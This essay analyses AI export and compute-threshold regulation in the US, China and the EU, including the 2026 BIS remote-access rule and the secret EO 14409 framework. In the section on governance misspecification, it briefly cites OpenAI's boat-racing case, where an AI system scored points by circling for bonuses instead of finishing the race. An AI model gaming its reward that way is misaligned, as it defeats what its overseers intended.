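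The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Suppose the Malaysian company has ordered another 2,000 chips for January to fill a hall it began building in 2025. It now needs a licence for them even if all its new customers are Malaysian.

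Regulators often soften such a change with a savings clause, which lets transactions already in progress finish under the old law. Morrison Foerster describes the one in this rule as a conditional 30-day clause for qualifying shipments already in transit. Chips on a ship on 19 November may qualify, but chips that the buyer had paid for and the manufacturer had not yet sent presumably do not. The clause does not protect the company's largest commitments, its building and its power contract, and the hall may stand empty while BIS considers the application.

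Chip designers face a similar change. Under earlier rules, a factory making an advanced chip must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre product unless it can show otherwise. For designers in certain countries, the November rule removes some ways to rebut this presumption. A designer that spent two years on a chip for some other purpose may therefore be unable to get it made in the way it had expected.

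### Ninety days to obtain a licence

BIS allows 90 days for existing services. A data centre that was providing significant compute to the restricted companies before publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, or "face future export restrictions". This provision changes the future consequences of past investment but does not penalise the earlier rental.

Ninety days is more than BIS has usually given. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set an effective date a little over three weeks after publication. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that the December 2024 rules took effect immediately but gave industry until the end of the month to comply with most provisions. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, allowed 120 days. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's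 *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that certain security requirements were delayed further.

| US rule | Published or in effect | Compliance due | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 chip controls | 25 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 23 days |
| December 2024 chip controls | 2 December 2024 | 31 December 2024 for most provisions | 29 days |
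| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January 2025 | 15 May 2025; January 2026 for some security duties | 120 days; about a year |
| November 2026 rule, new transactions | 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | None |
| November 2026 rule, existing services | 19 November 2026 | 17 February 2027 | 90 days |

The operator must obtain a licence in that time, which may be impossible even if it applies on the first day. American export regulations generally give BIS up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, and some delays do not count towards the limit. In practice, the operator would also need some weeks before applying to trace its customers' ownership and collect documents. Operators could always comply if the rule let those that applied within, for example, 45 days continue at their existing level until BIS decided.

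The operator also cannot predict the decision well enough to plan around it, because BIS will review applications case by case. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published two weeks after the rule, describes American policy as facing a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and compute. BIS might decide an application filed in December under either policy in February.

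The Malaysian company can avoid the question by cutting its Chinese customer from 1,000 chips to 758. It can do this within 90 days because it only has to switch off access, though it may break its contract unless the contract allows for a change in the law. Because the threshold is a number, the company knows exactly how far it must cut.

The exception for "commercial recommender systems" is harder to use. These programs choose what an online shop or social network shows each user, and BIS does not think they pose the same threat. But a cloud provider usually cannot see what a customer's computing is for, so a provider that wants to rely on the exception will need its customer's assurance or must negotiate new inspection rights before February.

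Comments close 29 days before the licence deadline, so BIS could in theory correct a problem in time. An operator cannot count on that and has to prepare for the rule as published. Comments made after a rule takes effect can improve it for later projects, but they come too late for a company that has already cancelled a contract.

### Had the earlier rentals been lawful?

According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule also contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Officials might therefore say that past conduct was always unlawful.

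Past BIS guidance mostly supports the operators. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion on grid and cloud computing that providing computing capacity in this way was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Wiley infers that before November 2026 American export controls did not bar data centres from providing remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the chips themselves would require a licence.

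BIS could reply that, although a rental is a service, somebody first had to ship the chips. BIS describes the new rule as "a logical extension of existing controls" and says that exporting advanced chips "for" companies based in China or Macau already requires a licence. If an exporter sent 1,000 chips to Malaysia knowing that a single Chinese company would use all of them for their whole working life, BIS could argue that the exporter had shipped them "for" that company, whoever owned the building. The 2009 opinion concerned access to computing, so it would not clearly protect the shipment.

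This argument is plausible for a buyer that was merely a front. It is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider with many customers, especially since BIS's press release presented the rule as "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. If the old controls had already covered these data centres, there would have been less to align. The wording does not settle the matter, because an agency may restate an existing duty to remove doubt. But a company that concluded from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that it could rent out its chips was reading them naturally.

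Companies had some warning that policy was changing. A BIS rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for licensing certain chip sales to China, including that the recipient rigorously screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. An operator could learn from this that BIS was worried about remote access, but not that a rental in Malaysia, outside that licensing scheme, was already illegal.

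The uncertainty about the past also makes the new rule harder to obey. To get a licence by February, an operator presumably has to describe the service it was providing in November. If BIS regards that service as an old violation, applying comes close to admitting one, and a cautious lawyer might advise the operator to end the service quietly instead. BIS would then lose information it wants. It could prevent this by announcing that it will not seek penalties for rentals before 19 November 2026 unless the parties concealed who the user was. That would separate the front companies from the operators that had relied on published opinions. American courts refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency fine General Electric for missing an obscure interpretation, which suggests that BIS might have trouble collecting penalties from those operators anyway.

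### China's draft list and immediate registration

A month before the American rule, China combined a public consultation with a duty that took effect immediately. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of exports that are prohibited or need a licence. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November.

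For large models, the draft restricts a model's core technology if it meets any one of three tests, as Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets them out for the magazine *Nanfengchuang*:

- training took at least $10^{26}$ floating-point operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at the world's leading level, meaning that it ranks in the top ten.

Separately, the draft would restrict models that provide services after being trained on "important" Chinese data, and prohibit the export of models trained on "core" data.

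A developer chooses how many parameters its model has, so it can apply the parameter test with certainty before training. It can also estimate its compute, within the limits of measurement. The ranking depends on what rivals release and which league table officials consult, so a model may enter or leave the top ten between the day a company agrees to license it abroad and the day of delivery. The three tests also cover different models. Rong reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

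These limits are still a draft for export licensing, but companies already have to apply them. From the day of the announcement until the revised list takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the Ministry of Commerce. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases where the technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign party. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Exporters must provide details of themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

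The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. This is not a retroactive penalty, because it changes only the future steps of an existing deal. But the drafting is careless, because the announcement requires registration *before* export, which is impossible for an export that began in September. The sensible reading is that the company must register before it does anything further, but the announcement sets no deadline for registering. It also leaves unclear whether a five-year licence signed in September became complete on signing or will be complete only when it expires.

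These defects matter less for registration than they would for a heavier duty, since a company in doubt can fill in the form. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an account from Chinese state media, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within days and went ahead with releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. It also reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and discussed it with leading firms, whose comments changed some of the technical limits. Large companies therefore had informal notice, but smaller ones may have had none. Even the lawyers who attended the discussions want clearer instructions on how to proceed.

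It is easier for a company to tell what it may continue doing than what it must register. The Ministry of Commerce explained in an official Q&A that offering a restricted model abroad through an app, website or programming interface will not count as exporting it, but installing the model on a foreign customer's own systems will. The list excludes models that developers have already published openly. *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网), notes that developers will be eligible for automatic licences for future open releases. Exempting published models protects people who relied on the old rules, and the government gives up little by doing so because nobody could recall the copies.

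The alternative to general rules is for officials to intervene in individual deals after the parties have made them. Rong traces the new policy partly to Manus, a Chinese AI company that moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026, Chinese officials prohibited the investment and told the parties to undo it. A founder planning a similar sale now at least knows before signing that a change of control abroad requires registration.

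### Later dates for older models in the European Union

The European Union gave developers far more time. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until 2 August 2025. The Commission can fine providers of these models only from 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, three years after the Act entered into force.

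The Commission's guidelines also take account of what a provider can no longer do. A provider of an older model does not have to retrain it or make it unlearn material where that is impossible for past actions. If information about the training data no longer exists, or would be disproportionately hard to recover, the provider must disclose and justify the gap. This directly applies Fuller's test of possibility, because a company that can still write a security plan for an existing model cannot produce records it never kept.

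However, the extra time depends on when a provider put its model on the market, not on when it began training. Suppose two developers started identical training runs on the same day in early 2025. If one released its model in July, it gained two more years to comply, while the other gained none if it spent September on more safety testing before release. A cut-off based on release is easy to verify, but it rewards developers for rushing to release just before it. The developer that waited knew about the Act throughout its project, but this long lead time was less useful because the Commission didn't publish its guidelines on how to count compute until July 2025, about two weeks before the duties began.

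The two-year transition may also exempt most models on sale in July 2025 for nearly all their useful lives, because they will have few users left by August 2027. The legislature could have kept the two-year period for documentation but required incident reports and basic security for older models within months, since neither depends on how the developer trained the model.

### When notice would defeat the rule

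Announcing a ban on chip sales three months before it takes effect gives buyers a reason and time to stockpile chips. It also gives those who intend to break the rule time to set up new companies and reroute orders. This is the main argument for making rules take effect immediately, and it is a good one when people could use the notice period to quickly do things that officials could not later undo.

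By that measure, shipments and rentals differ greatly. If chips last four years, a month's notice before a ban on shipments lets a buyer acquire four years of computing on every chip it can get delivered that month. The same notice before a ban on rentals gives a customer only one more month of computing, because the operator can then cut off access. BIS therefore had a stronger case for applying its licence requirement to new shipments at once than it would have had for cutting off existing services on the same day, and the 90-day period reflects that difference.

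Ninety days of rental still carries a risk. At 40 per cent utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP in that time, less than a third of the European threshold, but 10,000 perform about $3 \times 10^{25}$, enough to train a powerful model. A standstill would limit the risk by letting existing customers keep what they were renting on the day of publication but not rent more until the operator had a licence.

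The need for surprise also justifies short notice only if the rule is actually a surprise. Wiley called the November rule "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster thought that the industry had generally anticipated parts of it. Anyone who wanted to stockpile had months to do so. Honest operators had heard the same rumours, but without the text they could not know that the threshold would be 12,000,000 TPP or that linked sites would count together. For the parts that everyone expected, BIS could have published the counting rules and the application form earlier and withheld only the start date. Secrecy is easier to justify for the addition of five countries, since a smuggler who knew that Malaysia was next would have rushed shipments there.

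China accepted the opposite risk by publishing its draft list, which told companies which technologies it might soon prohibit them from exporting. In the meantime, it apparently asked them only to register. Registration does not stop a rush to export, but it lets the government notice one and bring the ban forward. A light reporting duty that takes effect immediately can therefore give the government time to consult properly on the heavier duty. This works only where officials can act faster than exporters, which is more likely for a negotiated licence than for a set of model parameters that someone can copy in an afternoon.

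A good reason for imposing a rule without notice covers only the conduct that notice would provoke. The fear of stockpiling justifies stopping new orders immediately. It is a much weaker reason to block an order that a known buyer placed and paid for a year before anyone proposed the rule, because that buyer was not reacting to the news. A savings clause could exempt such orders if the buyer proved their date and passed the usual checks on who would use the chips. The fear of evasion does not justify penalties for rentals that took place before the rule existed, because those rentals could not have evaded it.

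## Stability: changing a threshold that technology outdates

A government can announce every new rule well in advance and still make planning impossible if it changes the rules every few months. Fuller's test of stability is meant to prevent this. He considered laws that change too often closely related to retrospective laws, because both upset plans people made under the law as it stood.

Stability is hard to achieve with a compute threshold because the significance of the number changes as training methods advance. A threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP gradually comes to cover the wrong models if the regulator leaves it alone, but if the regulator revises it after every advance, a developer cannot rely on it for the length of a project.

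### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms and better data let developers reach the same capability with less training compute, but nobody knows exactly how much less. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed in February 2026 that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches its 60-fold figure by subjectively weighting different capability levels, and the median across those levels is 16-fold. An older estimate, that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, comes to about 2.5-fold a year.

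The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and researchers sometimes fit a trend to a handful of models. There may also be no single rate of progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to a few methods that improve efficiency more at larger scale. In its experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at $10^{15}$ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that pattern holds, a university gains less from the same methods than a frontier developer does.

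Developers have also changed how they use compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it much better than smaller rivals. European and state law count reinforcement learning toward the compute total, so the total still includes part of this shift, but it excludes compute used to run the model after training.

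More models exceed the thresholds every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its list of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 entries, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 had estimates above $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of 2028. Both projections draw on a database of notable models, so they probably miss some smaller ones.

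### Three years with the same number

Suppose a law starts with a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, when that much compute costs 7 million dollars and the largest training run uses $10^{26}$ FLOP. Suppose also that the largest run grows fivefold a year, a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, and the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, which is at the slow end of Ho's range.

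After three years, a developer can match the capability of an original threshold model with

$$\frac{10^{25}}{2^3} = 1.25 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

and the fixed threshold does not cover it. A model trained just below the threshold is now as capable as one that would have needed $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start. Yet the threshold has also fallen from a tenth of the largest run to less than a thousandth, so the law covers many developers far behind the leaders. It has become too narrow for one purpose and too broad for another.

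The regulator could avoid this by indexing the threshold, which means adjusting it automatically by a formula. But it would have to decide what the formula should hold constant.

| Threshold after three years | FLOP | Compute that would have given the same capability at the start | Cost of threshold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $10^{25}$ | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.5 million |
| Indexed to a fixed capability | $1.25 \times 10^{24}$ | $10^{25}$ | $0.3 million |
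| Indexed to a tenth of the largest run | $1.25 \times 10^{27}$ | $10^{28}$ | $310 million |

The two indexed thresholds end up a thousandfold apart. A threshold that holds capability constant would cover laboratories that spend a few hundred thousand dollars on a model. A threshold that follows the largest training run would exempt them, and Kumar and Manning expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. It would also let developers release increasingly capable models without any duties, as long as another developer had trained a much larger one.

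The capability index is very sensitive to the assumed rate of progress. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would fall to $10^{22}$ FLOP after three years, below the level at which the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose. At fiftyfold a year, it would fall to $8 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, which one A100 chip can perform in about three days.

### Governance misspecification and the supercomputer limits

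*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the research institute LawAI, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal proxy fails to serve its purpose. People comply with the measure in the rule, but the result is not what the lawmakers wanted. The term comes from AI safety research, where the equivalent problem is a reward that fails to produce the intended behavior. In 2016, OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to try to finish the race. It scored more by driving in circles and collecting the same bonuses repeatedly.

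Technology outdated American limits on supercomputer exports during the 1990s. The government wanted to keep powerful machines from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and set the limit at 195 in 1991. Foreign manufacturers soon sold ordinary commercial computers with speeds above the limit, so it hurt American exporters without keeping the machines from anyone. The Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, to 20,000, 28,000 and 85,000.

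Over nine years the limit doubled about once a year on average, but the increases were too irregular for exporters to plan around. The first came after three years and was nearly eightfold, while one in 2000 was only 40 per cent. By then the main problem was that engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so anyone could build a powerful system from machines below the limit. The government still kept MTOPS until 2006, and *The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts nearly seven years in which the measure had no significant relation to its purpose.

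Raising the limit was a sensible response to faster computers, but it could not address clusters. Those called for a different measure, such as the total across linked sites that BIS used in its November 2026 rule. Training thresholds face both kinds of change. A regulator can account for better algorithms, at least roughly, by adjusting the number. But if developers get more of a model's capability from the compute used to run it, a training threshold will not count that compute, whatever number the regulator sets.

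### Should the threshold rise or fall?

Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, argues that compute is a poor thing to regulate because developers already want to use less of it. American law imposes stricter duties on banks as they get bigger, but banks generally want to grow anyway. Compute, by contrast, is a cost, so a threshold gives developers another reason to use less. Ball's example is the AI company Cohere, whose open model outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters.

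Ball thinks regulators therefore have two bad options. They can raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute, but then it applies only to the largest companies, which already test their models. Smaller companies soon reach the same capabilities unsupervised. Or regulators can keep the threshold fixed and eventually supervise much of the industry. Ball would use compute thresholds for light reporting at most, and otherwise rely on existing law and technical standards for testing models.

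Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the first option. It argues that capabilities no model yet has, such as giving an amateur serious help with a biological weapon, will probably appear first in the models with the most compute, so regulators should have those models tested. If a generation turns out to be safe, they can raise the threshold for the next. Without a threshold, thousands of models that foreseeably pose no such risk would need tests that start-ups could not afford. For models that gain capability by reasoning longer, the article suggests counting more kinds of compute or adding a clause that covers models of similar capability, though it calls this "a bit of a fudge". Such a clause would also bring back the moving comparison that made the early version of SB 1047 hard to apply.

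In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) instead wants governments to keep the ability to prohibit the training of catastrophically dangerous models, which requires the threshold to fall as training becomes more efficient. If a single consumer graphics chip became enough to train such a model, control through compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose training more efficient. This would help keep the threshold stable, but researchers would have to know which improvements counted as advances in general capability, a much vaguer question than calculating whether a training run exceeds a threshold.

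These positions conflict less than they seem to. A government looking for new dangers should raise its threshold as the largest models grow, while one trying to contain a known danger has to lower it. Ball is right that a single threshold cannot serve both purposes. A law could use two, with a rising threshold for testing and a falling one for a capability that tests had already shown to be dangerous. The second would work only while the capability still required more compute than ordinary businesses use. Ball's criticism applies most strongly to a law that never states its threshold's purpose, because developers then cannot tell even whether the threshold will next rise or fall.

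### American thresholds from 2022 to 2026

The first American compute threshold for models lasted less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14110 set it at $10^{26}$ operations in October 2023 and authorized the Secretary of Commerce to update it "as needed on a regular basis", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. BIS proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before those rules became final. The following month, xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI believes exceeded the threshold.

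The executive order was revoked before technology had much time to outdate its compute threshold. The order allowed the threshold to be updated as algorithms improved, but a new president could undo the whole order as quickly as it was issued. The threshold outlasted the order because it reappeared in the AI Diffusion Rule and in California and New York laws, so developers could still use the records they had set up for federal reporting.

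Chip limits changed more often. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that combined high processing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A year later BIS dropped the connection test, and its new rule covered both modified chips. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned companies that she would control "the very next day" any chip they redesigned around a "cut line" to enable AI work in China.

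BIS had good reason to change the 2022 measure, because the A800 had shown that connection speed was a poor proxy for a chip's usefulness in AI. But Nvidia had obeyed the rule as written, and Raimondo's warning implied that designers could not rely on any published threshold. In 2023 BIS also added a lower threshold, which was a better way to deal with chips designed to fall just under the limit, because designers could see in advance which weaker chips would also need attention.

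In 2025 the US government repeatedly changed its position on Nvidia's chip sales to China, while the published performance thresholds stayed the same. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to fit the 2023 limits. Its TPP was about 2,370, less than half the main threshold of 4,800. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence for the H20 anyway, and Nvidia took a charge of 4.5 billion dollars for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it they would grant the licences. In August President Trump said the company would give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December he said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent.

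The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule that followed, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), on 15 January without prior public comment, and it took effect the same day. Exporters to China still needed a licence, but BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The rule's examples include the H200, whose TPP of about 15,800 is nearly seven times that of the H20, and AMD's MI325X, whose TPP is about 20,900. BIS therefore seems to have set the limit to include chips already on sale.

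Exporters could plan for some of the conditions more easily than others. An exporter could send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it shipped to customers in the United States, a limit it could check against its own sales records. It also had to certify that the exports would not delay any existing or new American order, but that depended partly on orders customers had not yet placed. Oddly, BIS would consider an H200 for a user in Beijing case by case, but kept the presumption of denial for a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia.

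By contrast, BIS tightened control of remote access in November, but relaxing a rule can disrupt plans just as much. A designer that started a deliberately weak chip for China in early 2024 and needed two years would have finished just as BIS opened a route for much stronger chips. Few customers would then have wanted the weaker one.

### Ways to change the number

Legislation gives the most public warning but is usually the slowest method. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025) shows that the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and that it was published in July 2024. If the compute needed for a capability halves each year, a threshold in the first draft would have been eight times too high by then. Legislators can be quicker, as when the Commission proposed a package of amendments in November 2025 and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) followed,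 dated 8 July. Still, a developer reading a bill cannot know whether it will pass, or in what form.

A legislature can instead delegate the power to change the figure. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" so that they "reflect the state of the art". Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend to six. This is much faster than passing a new law, but the Act gives no formula or timetable and doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which justify lowering the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability. It also mentions more efficient hardware, which justifies raising it if the aim is to spare small firms, and "the state of the art" suggests raising it as the leading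 models use more compute.

The Commission has left developers waiting to learn whether the threshold will change. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. In October, the European Commission (2025) published a technical report by outside experts on training compute thresholds. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to a change. A developer planning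 a run of $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP during those months had to prepare for the full duties knowing they might soon no longer apply.

Automatic indexing removes that wait. The usual proposal relies on "effective compute", which multiplies the compute a developer uses by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If $C$ is training compute and $g$ the efficiency gain since 2023, a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP at 2023 efficiency would cover a model when

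$$g \times C > 10^{25}$$

much as a tax threshold might be stated in 2023 dollars. The difficulty is measuring $g$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers one method. It places models on a common scale of capability, then looks for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. An agency could publish a figure from this method every year, but Ho's range shows how much the result might depend on a few models and on how the agency chose to analyse them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that effective compute ignores changes in society's defences. A capability that was dangerous in 2023 may be harmless once companies have repaired the software flaws it could exploit.

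Indexing the threshold to the largest training run avoids the need to measure efficiency, but it makes each developer's duties depend on what its rivals do. Developers do not always disclose their compute, and one unusually large run could raise the threshold for everyone else. The number of covered models would stay steady, which would help a regulator plan its staffing but would be less useful to a company trying to find out whether its next model will be covered. A legislature could also write a schedule of thresholds into the law, for example doubling the figure every January. Developers would then know future thresholds in advance, although the schedule might not match technical progress.

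With scheduled reviews, developers know when a threshold may change and can expect it to hold until then. In a survey cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, American agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval, such as every three years. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* warns that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality. Somebody must also have the power to act on a review. California's annual review of the definitions in SB 53 can end only in recommendations, so developers know when advice will arrive but not when the law will change.

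A sunset clause goes further and ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This prevents an obsolete threshold from surviving through neglect, as MTOPS did, but a company that knows the expiry date still doesn't know what will replace the rule. Officials may also keep a rule in force after it expires if they consider it indispensable. The US Congress let the Export Administration Act lapse in 2001, and presidents kept the export controls going through emergency powers, which they renewed every year until a permanent statute passed in 2018. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to an experimental reporting duty, which a government could do without, than to chip controls.

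### Changes that follow a published method

Many countries adjust tax thresholds for inflation every year without disrupting taxpayers' plans, because the method stays the same and people know when to expect the new figure. A compute threshold could change just as regularly and still pass Fuller's test if developers could roughly predict its future levels.

The method for adjusting the threshold has to specify when each new figure applies as well as how to calculate it. Suppose a developer starts a nine-month run of $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP when the threshold is $10^{25}$, and the threshold falls continuously at a rate that halves it every year. By the end of the run, the threshold is about $5.9 \times 10^{24}$, and the run is above it. If the law applies the threshold in force when training starts, the run stays outside the rules even though the threshold falls at the same rate.

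No method will anticipate everything. A formula written in 2023 would probably have concentrated on pre-training and missed much of what reasoning models gained afterwards, just as the MTOPS limits missed clusters. The regulator therefore needs some power to depart from its own method, and how it uses that power matters a great deal to the companies affected. The October 2023 chip rule and the April 2025 demand for H20 licences both upset Nvidia's plans, and neither followed a formula announced in advance. But in 2023 BIS published new measures that any designer could apply to its next chip. In 2025 it left the published measures in place and required a licence for a chip that satisfied them, so designers could not tell from the regulations what would be safe to build next.

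A published method also makes political pressure easier to see. France and Germany may have been right that $10^{25}$ FLOP had become too low, but wanting to help domestic companies is a different reason from the technological changes mentioned in Article 51(3). If the Commission had a published formula, it could raise the threshold as the formula required or explain why it was departing from it. With only the words "when necessary" to go on, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Commission changed the threshold because of better evidence about models or because of lobbying.

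## Publicity, generality and congruence: secret standards and orders to single companies

In the summer of 2026 the US government began to influence when developers could release their most capable AI models, largely through documents it did not publish. Generality and congruence matter just as much as publication in judging such documents. Officials who apply an unpublished standard can treat two similar companies differently, or depart from the standard altogether, without anyone outside noticing.

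### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order creates a category of "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide how capable a model must be to qualify. Officials share the resulting assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not itself define the category.

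The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask the government whether a model it was building would be covered. If it would be, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and would work with officials to select those partners. Trusted partners would get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Under another clause, nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory licence or any other compulsory permission for releasing a model.

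A developer can estimate before training whether a run will exceed $10^{26}$ FLOP, but not how the model will score on a test the developer has never seen. Being able to ask the government only partly solves this, because nobody can test a model until it exists in some form, so a reliable answer will come after the developer has spent much of its budget.

Published test results would help because a developer could compare its model with those the government had already examined. This guidance may be disappearing. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, had been told to stop publishing its findings.

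### A framework that only some companies have seen

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The next day, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, which agreed to the arrangement. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry still did not know which models it included, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were.

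An unnamed official told reporters that the framework was unclassified but that this did not oblige the White House to broadcast it. The remark appears in the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to sue four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. Protect Democracy asked for the text of the framework, the legal authority for it and the identity of the trusted partners, but not for the classified benchmarks.

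The government refused all of it on 30 October. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the two sides had struck an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld, which came to 60 pages:

- The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The grounds for withholding it include national security.
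- The record on legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which the government says is privileged because it includes internal legal discussion.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists.

The national-security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified. Either they classified some or all of the framework after August, or the unnamed official was wrong. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November.

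According to Semafor, more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right signed a letter asking for the framework to be published. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), one of the two groups that led the effort, warned in the letter that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that it is unclear whether the framework prevents a developer from sharing a model with other governments. A company that wanted to promise a foreign testing body early access would need to know that before it signed.

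For companies that did not attend the August meeting, this is a complete failure of publication. Those that attended have read the rules, or at least heard them, so the secrecy also raises a problem of generality, because a White House invitation determined who could learn the rules. Smaller developers could not check a claim by officials that only the largest developers build models anywhere near the threshold, because the threshold is secret. A small security firm that wants to become a trusted partner also has a reason to read the criteria, even if it never trains a model.

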